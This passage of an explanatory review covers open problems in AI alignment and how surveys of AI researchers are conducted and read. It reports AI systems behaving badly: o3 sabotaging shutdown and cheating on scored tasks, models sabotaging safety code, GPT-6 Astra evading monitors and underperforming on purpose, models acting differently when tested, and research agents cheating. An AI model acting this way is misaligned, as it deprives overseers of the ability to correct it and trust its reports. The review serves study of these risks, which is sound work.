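The matches are approximate because a broad heading such as "alignment" can cover several problems. MIRI's reliability problem disappeared from the later lists, although nobody had solved it. Researchers who studied trained networks did not much need a theory of agents that rewrite themselves while keeping their goals. Evaluation awareness was unlikely to appear in 2014 because no AI system at the time could recognise that someone was testing it.

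Everitt and colleagues also listed some less prominent problems. One was that subagents, which an agent creates to help with its task, might keep running after someone shuts down the original agent. Coding tools now routinely start subagents, and the Singapore Consensus lists safe delegation to them as a research need.

### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

Suppose a cleaning agent earns one point for each item it removes from the floor. If there are ten items on an office floor, the agent earns 10 points by clearing them. If it then spills them and clears them again, it earns another 10. After five rounds of doing what its objective rewards, the agent has 50 points, but the office is no cleaner than after the first.

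A designer could instead reward the fall in the number of items. If n₀ items lie on the floor at the start and n₁ after the first step, the agent earns n₀ − n₁ for that step, then n₁ − n₂, and so on. Over T steps the total is

(n₀ − n₁) + (n₁ − n₂) + … + (nₜ₋₁ − nₜ) = n₀ − nₜ, with t = T.

The agent now loses 10 points for spilling the items and earns 10 for clearing them again, so it gains nothing by repeating the loop. It can earn at most 10 points, by leaving the floor clear.

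This formula still assumes that the agent's count is correct. If a camera counts only visible items, the agent can throw a rug over all ten and earn the same 10 points with less work. The new reward also gives the agent a reason to interfere with people. The agent loses a point if somebody drops a wrapper at the last minute, so it would do better to lock the door. Amodei and colleagues found a similar flaw in penalizing an agent for any change to a room, since the agent would also resist changes that people make.

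None of these rewards takes the vase into account. A designer could compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, and penalise the difference. But doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Another approach penalises an agent for its influence over what happens next, measured in bits. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button that cuts power to a million houses would count as only one bit of influence, because the agent can either press it or not.

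Language models also find such loopholes. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 percent. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 runs. The model could see the scoring program in the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. When METR asked o3 whether its cheating matched what users wanted, it answered no. The model therefore pursued the score even though it could describe the intended goal.

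Developers still struggle to detect misalignment before release. In a September 2026 assessment of the break-ins by its own models, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has added a test with a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted targets, so the only honest result is failure.

### Goals that generalise wrongly

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose the cleaning agent earns a point for each piece of rubbish it removes and loses five for anything valuable it throws away. In all 1,000 of its training rooms, everything on the floor is rubbish. The agent would earn the same points by following the rule "remove rubbish" or the rule "remove whatever is on the floor", so training doesn't favor the first. In a new office with ten wrappers and a phone on the floor, it would earn 10 points under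 the first rule but only 5 under the second, because it would throw away the phone.

The agent can still see, move and lift well in the new office. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues call such failures competent errors. Their example is an assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. A less competent assistant would fail to book anything, which would usually do less harm.

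In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a video game. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level because it had learned to go right.

More recent experiments show that narrow training can change a language model's behaviour more broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. In a control experiment, training on the same code did not produce such answers when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a lesson on security. The first model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions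 as well as how to write insecure code.

Anthropic researchers reported a related result in November 2025, this time from training a model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. They first gave the model information about ways to cheat on the tasks. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12 percent of test runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, even though it still cheated.

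In both cases the researchers rewarded or demonstrated bad behaviour, so neither is a pure example of a model learning a wrong goal from a correct reward. The researchers also chose conditions likely to produce the effect. But the results show that developers can't predict what a model will learn just by checking each training example for the behaviour it directly teaches.

### Work that people cannot check

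Amodei and colleagues first described scalable oversight as the problem of supervising an AI system when people have time to check only some of its work. If a robot handles 10,000 objects and its owner can answer questions about only 100 of them, the robot has to infer how to treat the other 9,900 correctly. The problem is harder when people can't judge the work correctly even with enough time.

Suppose reviewers approve 70 percent of a model's sound reports, and 80 percent of its reports that are more persuasive but contain a subtle error. Training the model for approval will favour the flawed reports. Collecting more reviews would measure the approval rates more precisely but wouldn't remove the bias, because the reviewers' mistakes tend to be in the same direction.

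One proposal is to have AI systems help with the checking, for example by debating each other in front of a weaker judge. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four simplified games. They measured the gap in ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91 percent. At that gap, overseers succeeded 52 percent of the time in debate, about 14 percent in the deception game Mafia, 10 percent in finding hidden flaws in code, and 9 percent in a war game. These results depend on the rules of each game, so they don't predict success rates for real laboratories, but they suggest that the task makes a large difference.

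Another kind of experiment uses a weak model in place of human supervisors. Researchers train a stronger model on the weak model's answers and measure how much of the stronger model's ability survives. For example, the weak model might score 60 percent, and the strong model 80 percent when trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 70 percent when trained on the weak model's answers, the method has recovered half of the gap.

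Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents looked for better ways to do this. Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent of the gap in five days, while human researchers had recovered 23 percent in seven days. The agents used about 800 hours of research time and cost $18,000.

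The experimenters could measure the gap because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a system that knows more than they do would not have. The Singapore Consensus adds that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that companies now use as overseers. It also warns that better oversight methods could help companies build systems that humans can no longer monitor.

### Reading a model's reasoning

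If supervisors can't judge an answer, they might learn more from how the model reached it. Many language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors, usually other language models, can read these steps and report signs of cheating.

In a 2025 OpenAI study of a model that cheated on programming tasks, a monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught 95 percent of the cheating, compared with 60 percent for a monitor that saw only its actions. But when the researchers trained the model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it still cheated, and the signs in its reasoning became harder to find. It may therefore be best to use a monitor's warnings to investigate problems, not to train the model to avoid triggering them.

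A chain of thought can also leave out what determined the answer. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers asked models the same questions with and without a hint. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent.

Early in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their chains of thought, which was a good sign for monitoring. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. According to the news site Forkast, the system-card scores for this control are 16.1 percent for Sol and 60.9 percent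 for Astra.

OpenAI tested Astra with and without an incentive to evade its monitors, according to excerpts from the system card in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*. When told to evade them, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that most of its evidence comes from tests with such instructions, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. But monitorability also declined in OpenAI's standard tests, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease".

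OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less detection. If the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, the fall in monitorability makes the comparison harder to interpret.

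Critics were more worried about what other companies would do next. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) attributes their concern to looped Transformers, a design in which a network passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more of its work without written steps. Several safety experts feared that OpenAI's use of the design would normalize it and that others would take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called monitoring such reasoning valuable but "fragile".

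Mechanistic interpretability could provide a second source of evidence, since it examines the network's internal activity rather than its words. Some developers already use it to supplement their alignment tests. The Singapore Consensus says it is unclear how much the new techniques improve on simpler methods, so they can't yet replace a readable chain of thought.

### Models that recognise a test

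A safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for a small group of humans.

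Recognising a test becomes a problem when it changes what the model does. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evidence that this happens. They trained o3 to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the model also remarked more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks, covert actions became more common, though they stayed well below their original rate. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from the model's awareness of the test.

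By 2026, models' awareness of being tested had affected a real safety assessment. The Singapore Consensus reports that Apollo found so much of this awareness in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo did not think its tests could provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. More realistic tests might help, but developers would have to keep improving them as models get better at noticing small differences between tests and real use.

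### Whether theories of ideal agents apply to trained models

MIRI's approach rests on the old argument that resources help an agent achieve almost any goal. MIRI argues that staying in operation and keeping its goal unchanged help the agent in the same way. On this view, the argument applies to any capable agent, whether it is a neural network or a set of logical rules.

In 2025 the safety group Palisade Research tested whether language models would let someone shut them down. In one experiment, o3 was solving mathematics problems when it received notice that the computer would soon switch off. It sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an explicit instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. The sabotage looks like what the theory predicts.

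Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, offered a simpler explanation. The model had instructions to finish its problems and a warning of the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which took priority. When the researchers made the priority clear, the models they tested complied. Palisade later found that several models still sometimes interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, so ambiguity does not explain every case. But the sensitivity to wording is more consistent with a model weighing conflicting instructions than with one that has a fixed goal of staying on.

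Other critics question whether advanced AI has to be an agent. Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's argument that a collection of specialised AI tools could become superhumanly intelligent without any of them making long-term plans. In reply, Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern argued that people would give the tools more general abilities to make them more useful. Companies now sell agents that work for hours with little supervision, which mostly supports that reply.

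Theories of ideal agents have helped researchers more in deciding what to look for than in predicting how often it occurs. They gave researchers a reason to test for resistance to shutdown years before any model could resist. They cannot explain why o3 resisted in 79 runs under one prompt and 7 under another, because an ideal agent has no training history and does not misread instructions. MIRI has since shifted its main effort from this research to public communication and policy.

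### Whether AI systems can do the research

The April 2026 experiment on weak supervisors was one of several attempts to automate alignment research. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had introduced an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic's August study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered ten failures:

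- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in data)
- power seeking and reward hacking
- social bias and privacy violations

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, and described it in writing before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received scores from three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test questions, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general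 abilities.

The score measured how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closed. For example, a rise from 40 to 70 percent closes half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve performance on every benchmark to score above zero overall.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark hidden from the agents and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they improved almost every result. Anthropic reports that for deception, the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap, while the best human idea closed 20 percent.

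The comparison with human researchers favored the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to design a method, but could not see its results and revise it. The agents submitted about 150 methods per failure, and the study reports the best one. If all 150 were equally good and random error typically moved each score by two points, the one with the highest score would look about five points better than it was. This error is too small to explain the difference for deception. The agents' chance to learn from dozens of failed attempts could explain much more.

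In a further experiment, closer to how companies might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. However, the agent optimised for the same kind of simulated conversations used to measure the final score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

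Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. It covers only failures that existing tests can measure, and those tests only imperfectly reflect behaviour in real use. The researchers did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. They tested general ability only in mathematics, academic knowledge and following instructions, so a method might have damaged other abilities. The human participants may not have been the strongest in the field.

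The researchers also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, while others broke the rules on training data or misdescribed their plans. The researchers detected no cheating in the winning methods. But they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a system that did.

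*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger that would remain even if the agents were honest. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers people can't easily check. Automated researchers could produce a convincing but flawed case that the next model is safe, without them or their human supervisors noticing the error. More reviewers would help only if they made different mistakes. Ten reviewers who each miss a flaw 20 percent of the time would all miss it about once in ten million cases if their errors were independent, but 20 percent of the time if they all had the same blind spot. Copies of one model, trained on the same data, are likely to share many blind spots.

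The August study does not refute this argument, because it deliberately used problems that benchmarks could score. It cites the paper by Bowkis and colleagues as a reason to start with such problems. Supporters of automation can reply that checkable work takes up much of human researchers' time, so handing it to agents would free people for the rest. That is a good reason to automate work on reducing known failures, but a much weaker reason to trust an automated researcher's conclusion that a new model has no unknown failures.

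Teams of agents may also create problems that single agents don't. Anthropic has reported that groups of AI agents working towards a common goal found more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Researchers could test the worry about shared blind spots by planting known errors in alignment research and counting how many each kind of reviewer finds. Eric Gan and colleagues published such a benchmark in 2026, but its errors are deliberate sabotage of research code, which may be easier to spot than an honest mistake that the reviewer would also have made.

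## What polls of researchers measure

A research agenda records what its authors think is important. To find out whether their colleagues agree, several organisations have polled hundreds or thousands of AI researchers. The results depend on whom the pollsters invited, who replied, and how the pollsters worded the questions and combined the answers. A change in any of these can move a forecast by years or decades even if no researcher's views have changed.

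### Invitations and replies

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 that asked 549 people when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Those invited were people at conferences on AGI and at a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI society, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. The AGI group received a fifth of the invitations but supplied 42 percent of the 170 replies, because 65 percent of its members answered, compared with only 10 percent of the Greek society. Its median date for a 50 percent chance of such machines was 2040, while the other groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. The median for all replies was also 2040.

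Later pollsters approached far more people. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June 2024 they wrote to 99,516 researchers with recent AI papers on a preprint site. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260, or 4.3 percent of those invited.

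| Survey | Whom the pollsters approached | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Conference participants, a national society, most-cited authors | 170 | 31% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
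| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of preprints | 4,260 | 4.3% of those invited |
| AAAI, 2024–25 | Its own members | 475 | Not stated in the introduction |

A low response rate biases a poll's results only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In 2023 AI Impacts compared groups of invited researchers and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. This suggests little bias from the traits AI Impacts could check, but the organization could not know the opinions of people who never answered.

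### The AAAI panel and its survey

AAAI's 2025 study combined a panel of 24 people with a larger survey. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, chose the panellists. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly in monthly calls, and settled on the 17 topics. None of them listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the companies that were scaling language models fastest, though two people from Google helped with single chapters.

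*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey sent to AAAI's members. Of the 475 who answered, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

Respondents could skip whole topics, and most did. AAAI reports that slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). Brooks (2025) reports 36 percent for the questions in his chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety, such as 58.75 and 49.38, are consistent with a base of 160 people (94 and 79 of them), or about a third of the total.

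| Topic | People who answered | A main result | Same people as a share of all 475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | About 261 | 61.8% say human-level reasoning needs at least half symbolic AI | 34% |
| Perception and reality | About 171 | 79% say the perception of AI does not match reality | 28% |
| Ethics and safety | Probably 160 | 75% name misinformation as a pressing challenge | 25% |
| Embodied AI | About 147 | 75% say embodiment is important for future research | 23% |

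In the first row, 55 percent of the 475 participants is 261 people, and 61.8 percent of those is 161, or 34 percent of all participants. This assumes that all 261 answered the question. The views of the other 214 are unknown, so the share of all participants who agree could be anywhere from 34 percent, if all 214 disagreed, to 79 percent, if they all agreed.

The true figure for the group probably lies well inside that range, but there is reason to expect some bias, because 79 percent of the people who answered the reasoning questions said the topic was relevant to their own research. Researchers who work on reasoning are likely to know more about it than their colleagues, but they are also more likely to have built a career on symbolic methods, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

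The printed results on symbolic AI can also be summarized in more than one way. While 61.8 percent of respondents put the minimum share at half or more, 38.2 percent put it at a quarter or less. These add up to 100, so the options were apparently 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. Since 24.8 percent chose 75 or more, about 37 percent must have chosen exactly half. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that most members thought a "heavy dose" of the older kind of AI was necessary. It could also have reported, from the same data, that about three-quarters of respondents put the necessary minimum at half or less.

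The meaning of "half" is also unclear. A respondent might have been thinking of lines of code, computing time, or the number of reasoning steps a symbolic program carries out. In the dispute over symbols, researchers don't even agree on whether a language model that calls a proof checker counts as partly symbolic.

### What 76 percent agreed with

The best-known result from the AAAI survey, whose wording O'Donovan and colleagues quote, is that 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The 76 percent includes both researchers who think that scaling plus one new idea would be enough and researchers who think AGI is impossible. Answers could also depend on what respondents count as current approaches. Two researchers with the same expectations could answer differently if only one of them counts training by reinforcement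 learning, or a better memory for agents, as part of current approaches.

Journalists tended to make the result narrower or broader than it was. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models, although the article's text correctly refers to existing AI systems in general. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributes the scepticism to a panel of hundreds of researchers, merging the 24 panellists with the 475 people who filled in a questionnaire. If between 31 and 55 percent of respondents answered the AGI questions, as with the topics in the table, the 76 percent who expressed this doubt were only 112 to 199 people.

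The survey also predates the steep gains on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI. Some respondents may have based their answer on weaknesses that have since shrunk, though the gains don't prove the 76 percent wrong, since no benchmark score amounts to AGI. Respondents also gave no date by which anyone could check their answers.

In another question, 77 percent gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent to the direct pursuit of AGI. Few people would say they want an unacceptable balance, so the wording favors the first option regardless of respondents' views on AGI. The two options are also compatible, because a laboratory could pursue AGI and stop whenever the risks became too high. The Decoder reports that 70 percent of respondents opposed halting research until safety mechanisms are in place, so quoting only the 77 percent could wrongly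 suggest that most supported a pause. The Decoder also reports that 82 percent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop.

Brooks's chapter has a clearer example of a loaded question. In the survey, 79 percent of respondents disagreed that the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality. Brooks concludes that they found the perception "overblown". Most of them probably did, but somebody who thinks the public underestimates AI would also have disagreed. The next question was how the mismatch was hindering AI research, which assumes that there was a mismatch and that it did harm. Ninety percent chose one of the three harms listed.

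People who write up a poll can also explain away answers they don't like. Only 37.4 percent of respondents to the reasoning questions thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. The chapter's three chairs took this as a sign that someone should explain the importance of formal reasoning better. The result could equally mean that most respondents use the word "reasoning" more loosely than the chairs do.

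### Dates that depend on the question

AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers much the same questions since 2016. One of its two main forecasts concerns high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as AI that can accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerns full automation of labour, the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

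In the 2023 survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the forecasts were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. These dates are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Both questions were about feasibility, not the speed of adoption, though the word "occupation" may have led respondents to think of adoption. The people who received the question about occupations also had to consider several particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to notice the contradiction.

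AI Impacts varies the wording in a second way. In its fixed-years framing, respondents estimate how likely the milestone is by certain dates, such as 20 years from now. In its fixed-probabilities framing, they name the year by which the milestone has a given chance of being reached, such as 50%. The fixed-years framing has tended to produce later dates. Someone with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both, so the difference suggests that many respondents form their opinion while they fill in the survey.

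The published year also depends on how AI Impacts combines the answers. It fits a curve to each person's answers, showing the probability rising over time, then averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50 percent. Suppose three researchers give a milestone a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and two give it a 95 percent chance. The average is 62 percent, so the published year would be before 2040, although three of the five think the milestone will probably come later. If AI Impacts instead took the median of the years when each person's curve reaches 50 percent, the result would be after 2040.

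Polls can still be compared over time if their questions stay the same. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all of its questions were identical to those of 2016. Another group ran a follow-up survey in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, which made much of its data hard to compare.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. In the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved again, to 2042. Researchers probably did come to expect these dates sooner, since they had seen language models improve a great deal in the meantime. The size of the first shift is less certain, because AI Impacts had widened its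 sample from two conferences to six conferences and journals.

### Five percent, ten percent or three percent

Forecasts of catastrophe are even more sensitive to wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some participants how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Their median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked how likely this was to result from humans' inability to control advanced AI systems, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second question covers only some of the cases included in the first, so its probability can't be higher. Naming a cause seems to raise people's estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine.

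Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of participants gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so a few respondents with high estimates do not explain the survey's results. Still, 68 percent of participants thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that it treats researchers as people with privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. In their own survey, they asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk.

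| Most common worries in respondents' own words | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. The 3 percent figure is good evidence that extinction was not the main worry of most AI researchers in mid-2024. Even if researchers whose main worry was extinction had been half as likely as others to answer the survey, the true share would be about 6 percent.

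This result is much weaker evidence that researchers consider extinction improbable. A person can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control separately from extinction, at 4 percent, so as many as 7 percent may have named one or the other. They sent out their questionnaire two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so the answers don't reflect that incident.

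Offering a list of options can greatly change how many researchers name a concern, as the results on misinformation show. Three-quarters of those who answered AAAI's question chose misinformation, but they could select several challenges. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a single worry without offering a list, fewer than 9 percent mentioned it. The two samples differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. Most researchers apparently see misinformation as a problem, but few consider it their main worry.

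### How a poll ranks research topics

In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AGI laboratories, universities and civil society about 50 practices for the safety and governance of AGI, including pre-deployment risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders. A majority somewhat or strongly agreed that laboratories should adopt each practice but one. Because the survey measured only approval, respondents could endorse all 50 without saying which they would drop if a laboratory had the staff for only ten. The results can help a regulator learn what experts would accept, but they are less useful for managers and funders who have to set priorities.

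The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, came closer to asking about that choice in its 2025 survey *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*. It asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas on five-point scales. Importance meant how far a solution would reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and tractability meant whether an extra investment of about $10 million over two years would bring significant breakthroughs. Work on detecting dangerous abilities scored well, including tests for deception and for help with chemical or biological weapons.

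Two ratings do not make a ranking until somebody decides how to combine them, and multiplication is a common choice. Take two imaginary areas. Specialists rate area A at 5 for importance and 2.5 for tractability, and area B at 3.5 for both:

| How the pollster combines the ratings | Area A | Area B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two ratings | 3.75 | 3.5 | A |
| Product, with the scale numbered 1 to 5 | 12.5 | 12.25 | A |
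| Product, with the scale numbered 0 to 4 | 6 | 6.25 | B |

The specialists' opinions are the same in all three rows. The order changes in the last row only because the lowest rating counts as 0 instead of 1, which lowers every rating by one point before the pollster multiplies. Multiplication favours areas that do fairly well on both scales, which makes sense if an unworkable project is worth little however important its subject. But the choice between 0 and 1 for "strongly disagree" is arbitrary, so a pollster should check whether the top of the ranking stays the same with either.

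Small samples make a ranking even less precise. If ten specialists rate an area and their answers typically differ from the average by one point, the uncertainty in that average is about 0.3 points, and the uncertainty in the difference between two such areas is about 0.45. In a list of 105 areas, many neighbours will have average ratings closer together than that, so the difference between 20th and 40th place may mean very little. The positions of the few areas at the very top and bottom are more likely to reflect real differences in how specialists rate them.

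Another way to combine judgements is a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see a summary of what the others said, and may then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from many countries to rank risks. The procedure lets experts correct misunderstandings or learn from specialists in other fields. It can also lead them to conform to the majority, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had not seen one another's answers.

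### Whether the respondents would know

AI researchers are experts on how current systems work, but pollsters often ask them about matters outside that expertise. Forecasting the full automation of labour, for example, requires some idea of what surgeons and roofers do and what their work costs. The samples are also mixed. O'Donovan and colleagues included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it, and a quarter of their respondents did not say that their job mostly involves AI.

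People closer to the work have their own biases. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that company leaders expected AGI soon, while academics strongly disagreed. Critics attributed the leaders' optimism to the companies' need to justify their investments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge suggested that researchers who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies that pursue them. If he is right, a mostly academic sample such as AAAI's will lean towards doubt even if everyone answers honestly, and a sample from the companies will lean towards optimism. Company researchers may also have seen results that academics have not, so part of their optimism could rest on better information.

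Jensen and colleagues, who wrote for a body that advises on computing research in the United States, describe a related difficulty. People who make a new approach dominant concentrate on what it can do, and its limits become visible only later. Jensen and colleagues therefore held round-table discussions with fellows of AAAI and other researchers but did not take a vote. They listed six directions, including neural-symbolic, embodied and quantum AI, and required only that each be possible, not likely. This avoids treating a vote as a forecast, but it doesn't help a funder choose among the six.

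Asking about events in the near future is a more direct way to check forecasting expertise. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median estimate of an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

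The condition is easy to overlook. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and an even chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The institute's definition is also demanding, since the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters and AI Impacts' survey therefore both give 2047, but for different events.

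In another report this year, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is better evidence about expert judgement than any of the long-range polls, because these forecasts could be checked against actual results. It suggests that readers should be somewhat suspicious of the experts' later dates. But readers can't work out from it how many years to correct an AGI estimate by, because a model can exceed every forecast on a mathematics test while progress on lasting memory or reliable work on long projects stays close to what the experts expected.

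Nobody compares the answers to most polls with what later happens. Brooks's questionnaire included a proposal for a community repository of predictions about AI, with regular checks of their accuracy. His chapter reports 59 percent support for it, made up of 40 percent who agreed and 29 percent who strongly agreed. Those two figures add up to 69 percent, so at least one of the three is wrong.

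## How lists become funding calls, prizes and laboratory plans

Several funders have published calls that refer applicants to a list of open problems. Funders have to pay for the work, whereas researchers who answer a survey can rate a problem as important without spending anything on it. A funding call that refers to a list is good evidence that the list influenced the funder, but not that it changed what researchers do, because the people who win the grants may already have been working on the same problems.

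### The Future of Life Institute's grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. According to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that helped to organise it, the conference led to a paper on research priorities. Elon Musk, one of the participants, then gave $10 million for grants. *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016) dates the call for proposals to 22 January.

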